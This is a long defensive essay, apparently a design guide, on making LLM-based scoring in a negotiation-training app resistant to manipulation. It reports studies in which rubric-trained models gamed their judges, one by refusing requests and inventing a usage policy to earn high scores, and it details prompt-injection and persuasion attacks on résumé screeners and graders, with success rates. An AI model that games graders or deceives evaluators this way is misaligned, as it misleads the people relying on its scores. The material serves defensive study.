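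| Essays by learners of English | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

The plain checklist did about as well as the single score, since all four differences are within roughly one standard error. RULERS did much better on both kinds of essay. Some of that advantage may come from the adjustment, which could use several trait scores from RULERS but only one final score from each of the other methods. For the last two tasks, the human total also combined separate ratings, which should favour methods that score criteria separately.

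Removing the evidence step lowered agreement on all four tasks. On the argumentative essays, for example, it fell from 0.708 to 0.683. The drop was clearly larger than the standard error only on the structured-data task. Because citations have a small and uncertain effect on accuracy, the main reason to use them is that people can check them.

A developer who copies the adjustment has to protect the C + W limit, because RULERS fits a regression that can give some combinations of marks more influence than the rubric specifies. The app's code should adjust only the judged part of the score and then cap that part at 40 points.

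Other studies give mixed support for separate criteria. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) examined graduate students' academic writing in English as a second language. Models tended to agree better with human graders when they assessed nine criteria separately than when they assessed all nine at once. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a model could replace one human rater on 91 of 103 criteria without lowering agreement within the group of raters. The study left direct prediction of an overall score to future work, so it doesn't show which approach is more accurate.

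Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested eight models with six ways of writing checklists, applying a checklist only where a model's repeated judgments disagreed. Checklists produced a significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations when the models chose the better of two answers, but in none when the models scored single answers from 1 to 5. The models gave the final score themselves after ticking the items, so the study didn't test adding up the items in code. The human graders also agreed only weakly on the single answers, with correlations of 0.353 for the easy tasks and 0.519 for the hard ones, which makes any improvement hard to detect.

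Model judges can agree with each other and still share the same errors. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which evaluates answers to unsolved biomedical questions, replaced broad ratings with a frozen checklist, and the correlation between model judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. It did not measure agreement with human experts, so the higher correlation does not show that the scores became more accurate.

### Resistance to manipulation

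No published experiment seems to have attacked the same submissions under both overall and per-criterion scoring. Sahoo and colleagues showed that per-criterion scores can be inflated a great deal, but not whether a single overall score from the same models would have risen more. The code enforces the C + W limit regardless of the answer. Below that limit, nobody has shown that narrow questions make a model harder to manipulate.

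Narrow questions can also let scores be inflated without injection. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models trained to score well on rubrics. Some of the gains came from judges accepting that answers met criteria when stronger judges disagreed. But even when a strong judge applied the rubric correctly, a trained model could score higher while its answers became less precise, relevant and concise, because the rubric didn't cover those qualities.

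*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives figures for one such model. A judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including particular content. The trained model included more of that content, but its answers were less concise, less factually correct and worse overall.

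A learner in the negotiation app could do the same by pasting a list of standard questions into the first message. If a criterion covers only whether the learner asked about the customer's needs, a model that applies it correctly will give the top label and cite the message accurately. The developer can make this harder by changing the criterion to whether the learner used the customer's answer in a later message, and by requiring a citation from each of the two messages. The code can then check that the customer's answer came before the learner's use of it.

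## Isolating the scoring model

A model still has to answer the narrow questions about listening and tone. The model that played the customer is the easiest to use because it already has the conversation in its context, but it's a poor judge. Playing a realistic customer means giving way to a persuasive seller, while a judge should respond only to evidence for the criteria. The context also contains every concession the customer made. If the learner talked the customer into praising the negotiation, the model will have its own praise in its context when it chooses the labels.

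### Separating the judge from the customer

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared how models behave in conversation and as judges. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers selected questions on which another model had reached a different answer. They presented that opposing answer, with its full reasoning, either as the user's next message or in a new prompt that contained the question and both answers and asked the model to choose the more accurate one.

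The models adopted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% of the time as judges. GPT-4o mini was the exception and changed its answer more often as a judge. When their original answer was correct, the models abandoned it 45.2% of the time in conversation and about 31% of the time as judges. Confident assertion worked better than argument, and a casual message that stated the opposing answer without a reason succeeded 84.5% of the time.

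The original negotiation app encourages this kind of pressure by showing points on every turn and letting the learner dispute them in the next message. The effect there could be much larger or smaller, since the experiment used questions with definite answers, a single challenge and models from 2024 and 2025. A new prompt also leaves much of the problem unsolved, as the judges still gave up nearly a third of their correct answers.

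A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the software sends it again, so the developer can separate the two jobs without a second model. During the session, the model plays the customer and does no scoring. When the session ends, the code sends the criteria and some record of the conversation in a new call, which the learner can't reply to.

Scoring once at the end reduces the number of chances to influence a score. The original app resends earlier messages on every turn, so its ten messages have 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 chances in total. With a single scoring call, each message has one. The learner also no longer sees how the judge reacts to each message. However, if the same model plays both the judge and the customer, the customer's replies may still hint at which wording works.

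### What the scoring call receives

The developer also has to decide how much of the conversation to send.

| Input to the scoring call | How the learner can still influence it | What the judge loses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | Through any message | Nothing |
| Selected answers | Through the selected messages | The surrounding conversation |
| Free-text summary | Through anything the summary repeats or accepts as true | The learner's exact words |
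| Structured record | Through false values in the fields | Anything that has no field |

Tone depends on how the learner responds to the customer over several turns, so the whole transcript is the fairest input for scoring it. But it also exposes the scoring model to every manipulative message the transcript contains.

Sending the judge only *selected answers* works well for a criterion that concerns one moment. If the customer always raises an objection on turn four, code can send just that objection and the learner's next message, so a command on turn seven never reaches the judge. The selection has to follow a fixed rule, because a model that chooses the passages can be manipulated too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by displaying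 passages from the official leaflet. Although every passage is genuine, a user can still manipulate the model into leaving out a warning.

Replacing the transcript with a *free-text summary* removes the learner's messages, but the summary can still contain any sentence, including a command that the learner persuaded the summarising model to copy. The summary therefore has to go in a data block, like the customer's replies. A judge that sees only the summary also can't quote the learner's exact words, so code can't check its citations.

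Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through this problem for a medical chatbot. A model summarises a patient's symptoms, a database or a doctor supplies a diagnosis, and the model explains it to the patient. If only the patient's message is deleted before the explanation, the summary may still carry the injected text. Deleting the summary as well prevents this, but then the model can't tailor its explanation to what the patient described. Their third design keeps the symptoms in a fixed form with no open-ended text, so the form can't contain a command.

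A *structured record* applies the same idea to scoring. One model reads the transcript and fills in fields, such as whether the learner answered the objection and on which turn. The judge or scoring code receives only those fields. The record can store a turn number instead of a quotation, and code can fetch the quotation if a person reviews the score.

The fields can still contain false information even though they can't carry a command. A learner who controls the first model can make it record an answer the learner never gave, and every later step will treat that answer as fact. If the fields already determine the points, a second model adds little protection, and code might as well calculate the score directly.

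### One résumé per call

The designs above come from a catalogue of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply to ten applications. The patterns share the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. Of the ten applications, résumé screening is the closest to scoring.

The simplest screener puts the job requirements and all the résumés into one prompt. An applicant can then hide an instruction that promotes their own résumé or tells the model to ignore anyone who worked for a certain company. A safer version follows the *map-reduce* pattern:

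1. A model drafts the ranking criteria before it sees any résumés.
2. For each résumé, the software starts an isolated model that receives only that résumé and the criteria.
3. Each isolated model returns a score, or restricted values such as years of experience.
4. Code combines the results and returns the highest-ranked résumés.

An instruction to ignore other applicants now has no effect, because the model that reads it has no other applicants to ignore. In symbols, if xᵢ is applicant i's résumé and C is the criteria, then

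scoreᵢ = f(xᵢ, C)

and no other applicant's text appears in the formula. This stays true only if the developer keeps other routes closed. The isolated models can't share a memory or use earlier applicants' résumés as examples, and the criteria can't change after a model has read some of the submissions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious résumé can still raise its own ranking. They consider this tolerable, partly because an applicant could get the same benefit from a particularly good-looking résumé. But for an employer who wants a fair ranking, this manipulation is the central problem. It can also harm other applicants, even though their scores stay the same. If the employer interviews five applicants and a manipulated résumé moves from twentieth place to first, the applicant who was fifth loses an interview. Similarly, when a class is graded on a curve, one student's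 inflated mark can lower another's grade.

The pattern also can't protect a score based on several pieces of text by the same person. Suppose the app had a separate model score each of the learner's ten messages and used the median, so that a few inflated scores would hardly matter. That would work if ten different people had written the messages, but the learner can put the same manipulation in every one.

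### How one entrant can change another's result

Putting several entrants in one prompt saves developers money because the model processes the long instructions once instead of once per entrant. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, tested the risk of this kind of grouping with sets of five questions, one of which contained an instruction aimed at all five answers. Some instructions were to add a phrase, such as an advertisement, and others were to change the reasoning or the final answer.

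The attacks succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 69.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the injected instruction targeted the reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 92.0% to 24.6%. Groups of ten were almost as vulnerable as groups of five. Telling the model to handle each question independently cut the success rate below 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but reduced it much less on the small open models.

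These models are now old, and none was grading. But an entrant who can change the answer to someone else's mathematics problem could plausibly lower a rival's mark. Scoring each entry in a separate call prevents this, even if the model can be manipulated.

A drawback of scoring submissions separately is that the judge can't compare them directly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) explain that scores given one at a time can miss subtle differences and are hard to calibrate. For example, a judge might give 6 out of 7 to most submissions in a strong group, which makes it hard to choose between them.

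However, their experiment also found a benefit to scoring answers separately. They rewrote the lower-ranked answer in each pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference changed in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. In another test, both answers in each pair followed formatting instructions equally well. Separate scores were identical for 85–93% of these pairs, while direct comparison produced a tie for only 2–7%.

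All four judges in that study were open models, and the rewritten answers differed from the originals only in style. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) also found that persuasive language could overturn correct rankings in direct comparisons. So a developer who gives up direct comparison probably loses some precision but makes the scores less sensitive to style.

Reference sessions can recover some of the precision. The developer writes a weak, an average and a strong negotiation, agrees their scores with experienced trainers, and includes all three in every scoring call. The judge can then compare each learner with these sessions, and no learner's text reaches another learner's call. If two applicants are close to the cut-off, a person can compare them side by side.

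### The two-model pattern and CaMeL

The map-reduce design is a special case of a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The pattern uses a *privileged* model, which can use tools such as email but never reads untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes information between them. It never shows the privileged model free text written by the quarantined model, but it may pass on a category from a fixed set after checking it.

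In a scoring system, the judge is the quarantined model and the scoring code is the controller. A privileged model is usually unnecessary because the developer has already decided what happens to the score. The pattern stops a manipulated judge from emailing the employer or opening another learner's file, but the judge still chooses the labels.

The same weakness affects assistants. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The document then goes to the wrong person, even though the privileged model never reads the attacker's text.

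DeepMind's system, CaMeL, handles this by tracking where each value came from. It turns the user's request into a short program before reading any outside text, and an interpreter runs the program. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted because it came from the notes. A rule can then require the user's approval before the email is sent, unless the address is already on a trusted list.

This works for an address because the system can check the address against a source other than the notes. A score for tone comes entirely from the learner's text, so every such score is untrusted. A rule based on trust would therefore have to either reject every tone score or accept the manipulated ones along with the rest.

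Tracking where data comes from is still useful for the rest of the scoring system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes checks on individual tool calls that consider the origin and context of the data. Besides accepting a sale price only from the offer form, the app could take the learner's identity only from the login, so that no text in a transcript can send points to someone else's account.

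### An adaptive test of defences outside the model

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) tested a defence of this kind, Progent, against an *adaptive attack*, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Progent uses code to check each tool call against a set of rules before the call takes effect, but a language model writes the rules and can widen them during a task.

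The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and it carried out banking, messaging and office tasks while reading text that contained injected commands. The adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already approved, in the hope that the rule-writing model would allow it. These are the averages over three runs:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
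|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the gentler wording aimed at the rule-writing model may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The study covers one defence, one small model and one handwritten attack. It hasn't been peer reviewed, and the company behind it, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. With the defence in place, the agent also completed far fewer tasks and the system made about 15 times as many model calls.

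The study supports enforcing limits on actions in code, and the same approach works for scoring: a judge without permission to edit records can't edit them, even if it is manipulated. The attack through the rule-writing model targets the one part of the defence where a model decides what to allow. A scoring system has the same weakness if a model sets the weights or the pass mark after reading a submission.

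The success rates don't carry over to scoring models. An attack on the agent counted as successful when the agent carried out a forbidden action, but a scoring model is allowed to return the top label, even when it has been manipulated into doing so. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that stay within permitted actions, which include every manipulation of a scoring model that returns valid labels. They name testing such attacks as the next experiment.

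Defences for agents usually treat the user's messages as trusted and everything else as suspect, but in scoring, the user has a reason to cheat. When an agent has to act on untrusted text, systems such as CaMeL prompt the user to approve the action. Asking a learner to approve their own high score would be pointless, so a teacher or an employer has to approve it instead.

### Repeated attempts

Isolation stops the learner from arguing with the judge during a session, but a learner who can start again and see each score can still experiment. They can add a sentence, keep it if the total rises, and try another. Over many sessions, they can find a manipulation that works, even if they know nothing about the criteria.

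Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for an automated attacker that adjusted its attempts. In coding tasks, it succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly on some targets but fail many times on others. Going from one attempt to ten added about 29 percentage points, and the next ninety attempts added about the same. If scoring follows a similar pattern, a limit of three attempts would prevent much more cheating than a limit of fifty.

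Repetition also helps learners who don't cheat, if the app keeps their best result. Suppose a learner deserves 55 points, and their total varies randomly around that with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five sessions will average about 55 + 1.16 × 5, or 61, which is a pass. Counting only the last session removes most of this advantage, though a learner can still use the earlier sessions to look for ways to manipulate the score.

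### How much feedback to show

Every result the app shows tells a cheat something about the judge. For the 40 points that depend on the model, the options look like this:

| Shown after each session | Possible results | Use to an honest learner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | None |
| Pass or fail | 2 | Whether to keep practising |
| Total for the conversation | 11 | General progress |
| Label for each of the five criteria | 243 | Which skills to work on |

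With five labels, a cheat can test a different manipulation for each criterion in the same session. Written comments may help a cheat even more, since Li and colleagues thought their automatically refined attacks were weak because the scores came without explanations. But honest learners need explanations most, and training software that hides them loses much of its value. Nobody seems to have measured how much hiding explanations reduces learning, or how much cheating it prevents.

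The developer can avoid part of this trade-off by separating practice from assessment. Practice sessions are unlimited and give detailed comments, but don't count. The learner gets two or three assessed sessions, and the app releases the results only after the last one. The practice comments can't come from the judge that marks the assessment, or the learner could perfect a manipulation in practice and reuse it. Using a different model for practice makes reuse harder but doesn't rule it out, since Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks on one open model worked on another more than half the time.

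Feedback based on recorded events is less risky. After a practice session, the app can show the price the learner achieved, the most the customer would have paid, and how close the learner's estimate of the budget was. No wording can change these figures. The customer's limit is different in every session, so revealing it afterwards doesn't give the learner an answer to reuse.

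## False claims and persuasive wording that pass every boundary

A learner can gain points by lying even when an isolated judge receives their text in a data block, answers narrow questions and returns only valid labels. Suppose one criterion is whether the learner offered the customer something of value besides a lower price. The learner falsely writes that the warehouse has confirmed free delivery by Friday. The model correctly treats the sentence as data and still gives the top label.

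The score has to depend on what the learner writes. If it depends only on that text, two learners who make the same claim in the same words get the same score, even if the claim is true for one and false for the other. A perfect judge couldn't tell them apart without information from outside the text.

Persuasive wording such as flattery changes x without changing the quality of the work, so a better judge could in principle ignore it. The defence is therefore to use better judges or make fewer points depend on them, whereas false claims have to be checked against outside evidence.

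### What applicants hide in real résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text that a human reader couldn't see. Their main detector works in two stages:

1. Code measures each piece of text in the PDF and picks out anything smaller than 4 points, nearly the same colour as its background, or almost without visible ink.
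2. A language model reads only those excerpts and decides whether each is an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template.

A slower detector gives a vision model the page images and the extracted text, and asks which words are missing from the images. Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on 62,029 of the résumés and checked samples by hand. They found manipulation in all 100 sampled résumés that both detectors flagged, and in 60 of the 100 that only the main detector flagged. They estimate that 86% of the main detector's alerts were correct.

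The main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the full collection. Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases, but removing the estimated false alarms lowers the figure to about 0.9%. They checked only 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no missed cases, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. The true share could therefore be slightly under 1% or several times higher. It also excludes applicants who listed an invented job in ordinary visible text.

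No explicit instruction appeared in 90.5% of the flagged résumés in one dataset and 95.7% in the other. Most of these applicants hid lists of skills. Others hid invented experience, qualifications, or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. Some of the hidden lists date from 2019, when employers were already using keyword searches, so not all of this text was meant for language models.

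General-purpose injection detectors did badly on such text. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, PromptArmor found seven and PromptGuard five. DataSentinel found 87, but more than 99% of its alerts were wrong. A hidden list of skills reads like an honest one. The résumé detectors succeed only because they look for hidden text, so they also miss the same false list when an applicant types it in plain view.

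### Whether invented qualifications work better than commands

Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer invented qualifications to commands because screening software may discard commands. The software often sorts a résumé into fields for skills, experience and education before scoring it. A command doesn't belong in any of those fields, whereas an invented skill does and can raise the score. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and didn't test it. Their data contain no hiring decisions, and they didn't try the hidden text on a working screener, so the study doesn't show which of the applicants' attempts succeed.

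Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, did measure success, but on the full text of profiles, without extracting fields first. Models sorted 150 pairs of candidates and jobs into "not a match", "potential match" or "strong match". An attack succeeded if it moved the candidate up at least one level. These are the averages over 12 model settings, with and without a sentence in the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat:

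| Hidden text | Success without the warning | Success with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Command to treat the candidate as a strong match | 32% | 14% |
| Invented work experience | 41% | 20% |
| Keywords from the job description | 24% | 10% |
| False notice that the job requirements have changed | 67% | 50% |

Invented experience worked better than the command in 10 of the 12 settings. But the command worked better than keywords in 10 of the 12, and keywords are the closest match to what most real applicants hide. The categories also overlap, since the invented experience came with a line claiming that the candidate met every requirement, and the false notices included direct commands. On raw text, then, a detailed false history may well work better than a command, but a list of skills probably doesn't. Whether field extraction reverses that order is unknown.

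The warning also hurt honest candidates, whose acceptance rate fell from 46.2% to 33.7%. In the Michigan State study, instructions to ignore manipulation and grade the rest barely changed honest scores. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but developers have good reason to tell a model to disregard suspicious text and leave any punishment to a person.

### One sentence of praise among ten candidates

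A sentence in a résumé can raise a candidate's ranking without giving the model a command or adding to the candidate's qualifications. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked models to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job, all for candidates with five years of experience. They then added one sentence to a single résumé, describing the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, and compared the new ranking with the original.

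With DeepSeek-V3.2, the candidate rose in 86.2% of rounds, by an average of 4.2 places. Both figures are close to the maximum, because a candidate who is equally likely to start in any of the ten places is already first 10% of the time and can rise by only 4.5 places on average. With GPT-4o-mini, the same sentence worked in 7.4% of rounds. A direct command to rank the candidate above everyone else succeeded in 85.4% of rounds on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 59.7% on GPT-4o-mini. A developer who had tested GPT-4o-mini only with praise would have badly underestimated how easily a user could manipulate it.

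The ten candidates were equally good, so no ranking of them could be wrong. Baxi and colleagues ran another test with five stronger candidates, who had ten years of experience, and five weaker ones. On DeepSeek-V3.2, praise raised a weaker candidate in 41% of rounds, and the average rise over all rounds was three places. With the command, the average rise was 6.5 places. If the weaker candidates normally fill the bottom five places, the command would move a typical one from eighth to first or second, ahead of nearly all the stronger candidates.

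The advantage shrank as more candidates used the same sentence. On DeepSeek-V3.2 it had almost disappeared once about 80% of the résumés contained that sentence. This is largely because candidates were ranked, and they can't all move up. A pass mark doesn't provide this protection. If a flattering sentence adds five points in the negotiation app, it adds five points for every learner who copies it, so a whole class could pass by using it.

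The experiment tested two models on one job, and the models saw all ten résumés together. Scoring each résumé in a separate call might weaken the effect, because Tripathi and colleagues found that judges were less sensitive to style when they didn't compare answers directly.

### False authority and answers with almost no content

Mathematics is a cleaner test of persuasion because wording can't make a wrong solution right. *Can You Trick the Grader?* gave 14 judge models flawed solutions to score from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. A false claim that an expert had approved the solution raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores by 3% to 6%, but lowered GPT-4o's on five of the six sets of problems. The most damaging sentences appealed to consistency by suggesting that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. The largest single increase was 8%, about 0.3 points on the five-point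 scale. Combining two kinds of persuasion raised one model's scores by up to 10.6%.

Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some kinds of persuasion but not others. Asking it to reason step by step before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because the judge often worked the persuasive claim into its justification. The researchers tested both remedies on only one model and one set of problems, and all the judge models are now old. The score increases from persuasion are small, but they could still lift a learner from just below the pass mark to a pass.

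An answer can also score well without doing the task. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a small Llama model trained for high scores learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare the refusal appropriate. When GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, judged creative-writing tasks, the trained model's answers beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The strategy also fooled gpt-oss-120b, although the researchers had added a rule against such tricks to the scoring prompt. A person is unlikely to find this strategy by hand, because the training ran for up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours on many processors, but others can copy it once someone has found it.

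Long, polished answers can also lack substance. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write scientific papers about experiments that nobody had run. The papers contained no hidden commands, and GPT-5 had no information about the reviewing system. It used strategies such as exaggerating results, selecting favourable comparisons and adding impressive-looking statistics. Three OpenAI models reviewed the papers, with an acceptance threshold set from 200 real conference submissions. They accepted up to 82.0% of the fabricated papers, depending on the strategy.

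The reviewers often raised concerns about integrity and still gave scores high enough for acceptance. A developer could write code that sends every paper with such a concern to a person, whatever its score. However, the models did barely better than chance when Jiang and colleagues asked them specifically to detect fabrication, so this rule would probably delay many honest authors and miss many dishonest ones.

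Badly written criteria give empty answers higher scores. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes criteria that a writer can satisfy with keywords, headings or text formatted like a citation. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for improving rubrics, checks for criteria that reward announcing a method instead of carrying it out, and for prohibitions that an empty answer would satisfy. For a similar reason, the judge prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) forbids the judge from giving a near-perfect score just because it found no obvious error.

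### How code can pass on a false judgment

If code calculates a score from a structured record, any false value the model entered will affect the score. For example, if the model accepts the learner's false claim and marks the delivery as confirmed, the code awards the points every time, and the audit log still looks precise.

hexisteme (2026), in *If an LLM Extracts the Inputs, Is Your Deterministic Score Really Deterministic?*, a pseudonymous developer's blog post, describes this failure in a program that rates options such as software libraries. A model collected the information and code calculated a score from 0 to 100. One candidate had nine unverified signals from the web and a single verified fact. The code gave it 94 points and recommended adopting it. The program did require a minimum number of verified facts, but the candidate met that minimum, and the unverified signals then supplied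 most of the score. After hexisteme changed the code to use only verified values for credit, the recommendation for the same candidate became "avoid". These results are self-reported and come from one program, but the error is easy to reproduce on paper.

To prevent it, the developer stores a source with every fact and makes credit depend on that source:

points = w × v × t

Here w is the weight of the fact, v is its value between 0 and 1, and t is 1 if the user couldn't have written the fact and 0 otherwise. The code sets t from its own record of where the value came from, since a manipulated model could label an invented fact as verified. Applied to the negotiation app, the rule looks like this:

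| Fact | Source | t |
|---|---|---|
| The customer accepted $920 | The code's comparison of the offer with the customer's limit | 1 |
| The warehouse confirmed Friday delivery | The learner's message | 0 |
| The warehouse confirmed Friday delivery | A reply stored by a simulated warehouse system | 1 |
| The product has a five-year guarantee | The developer's product sheet | 1 |

The learner types the $920, but the points depend on the acceptance, which only the code can record. Similarly, the learner can request a delivery slot through a form but can't write the warehouse's reply. Facts with t = 0 can still appear in the conversation and influence the customer. If the developer wants a model to award points for these facts, those points belong under the cap on judged points, W, not with the code-checked points, C.

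Checking that a fact comes from a respectable website isn't enough. hexisteme's code accepts a value only from an approved web address, which blocks imitation sites. But many official sites publish text that their users write, such as profiles on a professional network or descriptions in a software registry, so the developer also has to record who could have written each field. hexisteme acknowledges that a model can visit the right page and still misreport it, and suggests fetching the page again independently and comparing the values. Where the source has a fixed format, having code read the value directly is simpler.

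hexisteme's program treats bad news differently. An unverified warning can lower a score, although unverified praise can't raise it. This stops a candidate from escaping a penalty by making the evidence for it look weak, and it suits a choice between software libraries. It's harsher when the candidate is a person, because a model that wrongly reports an insult would cost an honest learner points. *SoK* (2026), which examines the grading of legal exam answers, proposes that a failed quotation check should count as a system error and never as a deduction. For the negotiation app, a sensible compromise is to withhold credit for unverified good news and send unverified bad news to a person before deducting anything.

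### Four outside checks

The developer can get facts that the user didn't write in several ways, and each suits different claims.

| Check | What it verifies | Main costs | How it can harm honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed test | The work does what the test requires | Writing tests and running untrusted code safely | Correct work in an unexpected form can fail |
| Official record | An event happened or a qualification exists | Access, fees, consent and delays | The record may be missing, out of date or under a former name |
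| Follow-up question | The person can explain or use what they claim to know | Time for the user and the assessor | Nervous people and second-language speakers may do worse |
| Human review | The evidence as a whole supports the score | Trained staff for every case | Reviewers disagree and can be biased |

*Executed tests* work well for programs and calculations. If a student claims that a program sorts a list correctly, a test can run it on lists the student hasn't seen. The program has to run separately from the software that records the result, or it could record a pass for itself. Tests also can't detect errors in behaviour they don't cover or assess how clearly the student explained the program.

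An official record can confirm that an applicant has a degree or worked somewhere for five years, but not how good they were at the job. Requiring a record for every claim would also penalise people with informal work, foreign qualifications or former employers that no longer exist. It would be fairer to give these applicants another way to prove their claims.

A *follow-up question* tests knowledge that a record can't show. For example, an applicant who lists a programming language can be asked to explain a short piece of code in it. But the user also writes the reply, so a model that grades it can be persuaded in the same way. The negotiation app can avoid this by asking the learner to choose the customer's main concern from a list after the session, and having code compare the choice with the stored answer. A wrong answer may mean only that the learner forgot, so it shouldn't cancel points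 for a sale that the code has already recorded.

*Human review* is the most flexible check, but reviewers are inconsistent. Mu and colleagues asked three people with experience of hiring for software jobs to assess 61 pairs of candidates and jobs. All three agreed on whether the candidate was a match for only 41% of the pairs. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) cites an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, in which a second, independent committee reached a different decision on 23% of papers, and about half of the accepted list changed. A reviewer who sees only the user's text has no more information than the model about whether a claim is true. Reviewers are therefore most useful when they can also see the records and the developer has told them which claims nobody has verified.

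Reviewing everything would use up most of the time that automatic scoring saves. If each check took five minutes, reading all 62,029 résumés in Zhang and colleagues' comparison would take more than 5,000 hours, while reading only the 793 that the main detector flagged would take about 66 hours. Roughly 110 of the flagged résumés would belong to applicants who had done nothing wrong.

That selection finds only hidden text. To catch visible lies and persuasion as well, the app can select sessions by whether unverified points decide the result. If C is the learner's code-checked points, J the points the model awarded and T the pass mark, a person reviews the session when

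C < T ≤ C + J

A learner with 62 code-checked points passes without a review. A learner with 45 code-checked points and 18 from the model has a total of 63, so a person checks the model's 18 points before the app reports a pass. Baxi and colleagues also recommend closer scrutiny near decision thresholds, where a small change in the score can change the outcome. This rule only guards against undeserved passes, so learners who fail should be able to request the same review, in case the model scored an honest but plainly worded negotiation too low.

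## Testing whether a scoring design resists manipulation

The app's code limits how many points the scoring model can add, and the developer can test that limit without a language model. Measuring how well the model itself resists manipulation requires running it many times.

### The hostile stub

The replay check for the app without a points field, in which a short program replaces the model, can be adapted to test this limit. The program, called a *hostile stub*, returns the most favourable output the schema allows. Since the model may award up to 40 points, the developer checks that the total never exceeds C + W, the code-checked points plus the weights of the judged criteria:

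1. Save several sessions and work out their code-checked points by hand.
2. Run the scoring code with a stub that gives every criterion the top label and quotes words the learner really wrote.
3. Compare each total and decision with the expected ones.
4. Repeat with outputs that break the schema, such as an extra field, a criterion that appears twice, a huge number or no readable answer.

The quotations have to be genuine. If the stub invents them, the citation check rejects every label, so the total stays low and the limit isn't tested.

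Suppose the app uses the 60–40 weights, requires at least 30 code-checked points, and sends a session to a person when judged points decide the result. The stub should then produce these results:

| Saved session | Code-checked points | Highest total | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 40 | Fail |
| Sale at $899 | 29.7 | 69.7 | Fail |
| Sale at $900 | 30 | 70 | Human review |
| Sale at $1,000 | 60 | 100 | Pass |

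Five criteria with three labels each have 243 combinations, so the developer can try all of them on every saved session. The scoring code is deterministic, so each combination needs only one run per session, and a single total above the limit means the code has a bug. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, a Substack post, describes a similar test of whether an AI agent system independently rejects an unsafe model output before acting on it.

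A stub can't measure how often a real model would return such an output. This also applies to a stub that resists commands, like the program that stood in for the screener in the ResumeShield experiment.

### How much scores vary without manipulation

To measure a real model's resistance, the developer scores the same session with and without a manipulation. A single comparison can mislead, because a model may give different scores to identical work. Hajizada and colleagues measured this by grading the homework of 23 students five times with each of four models:

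| Model | Students with five identical totals | Largest range for one student |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points |
| gpt-5-mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points |
| gpt-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points |

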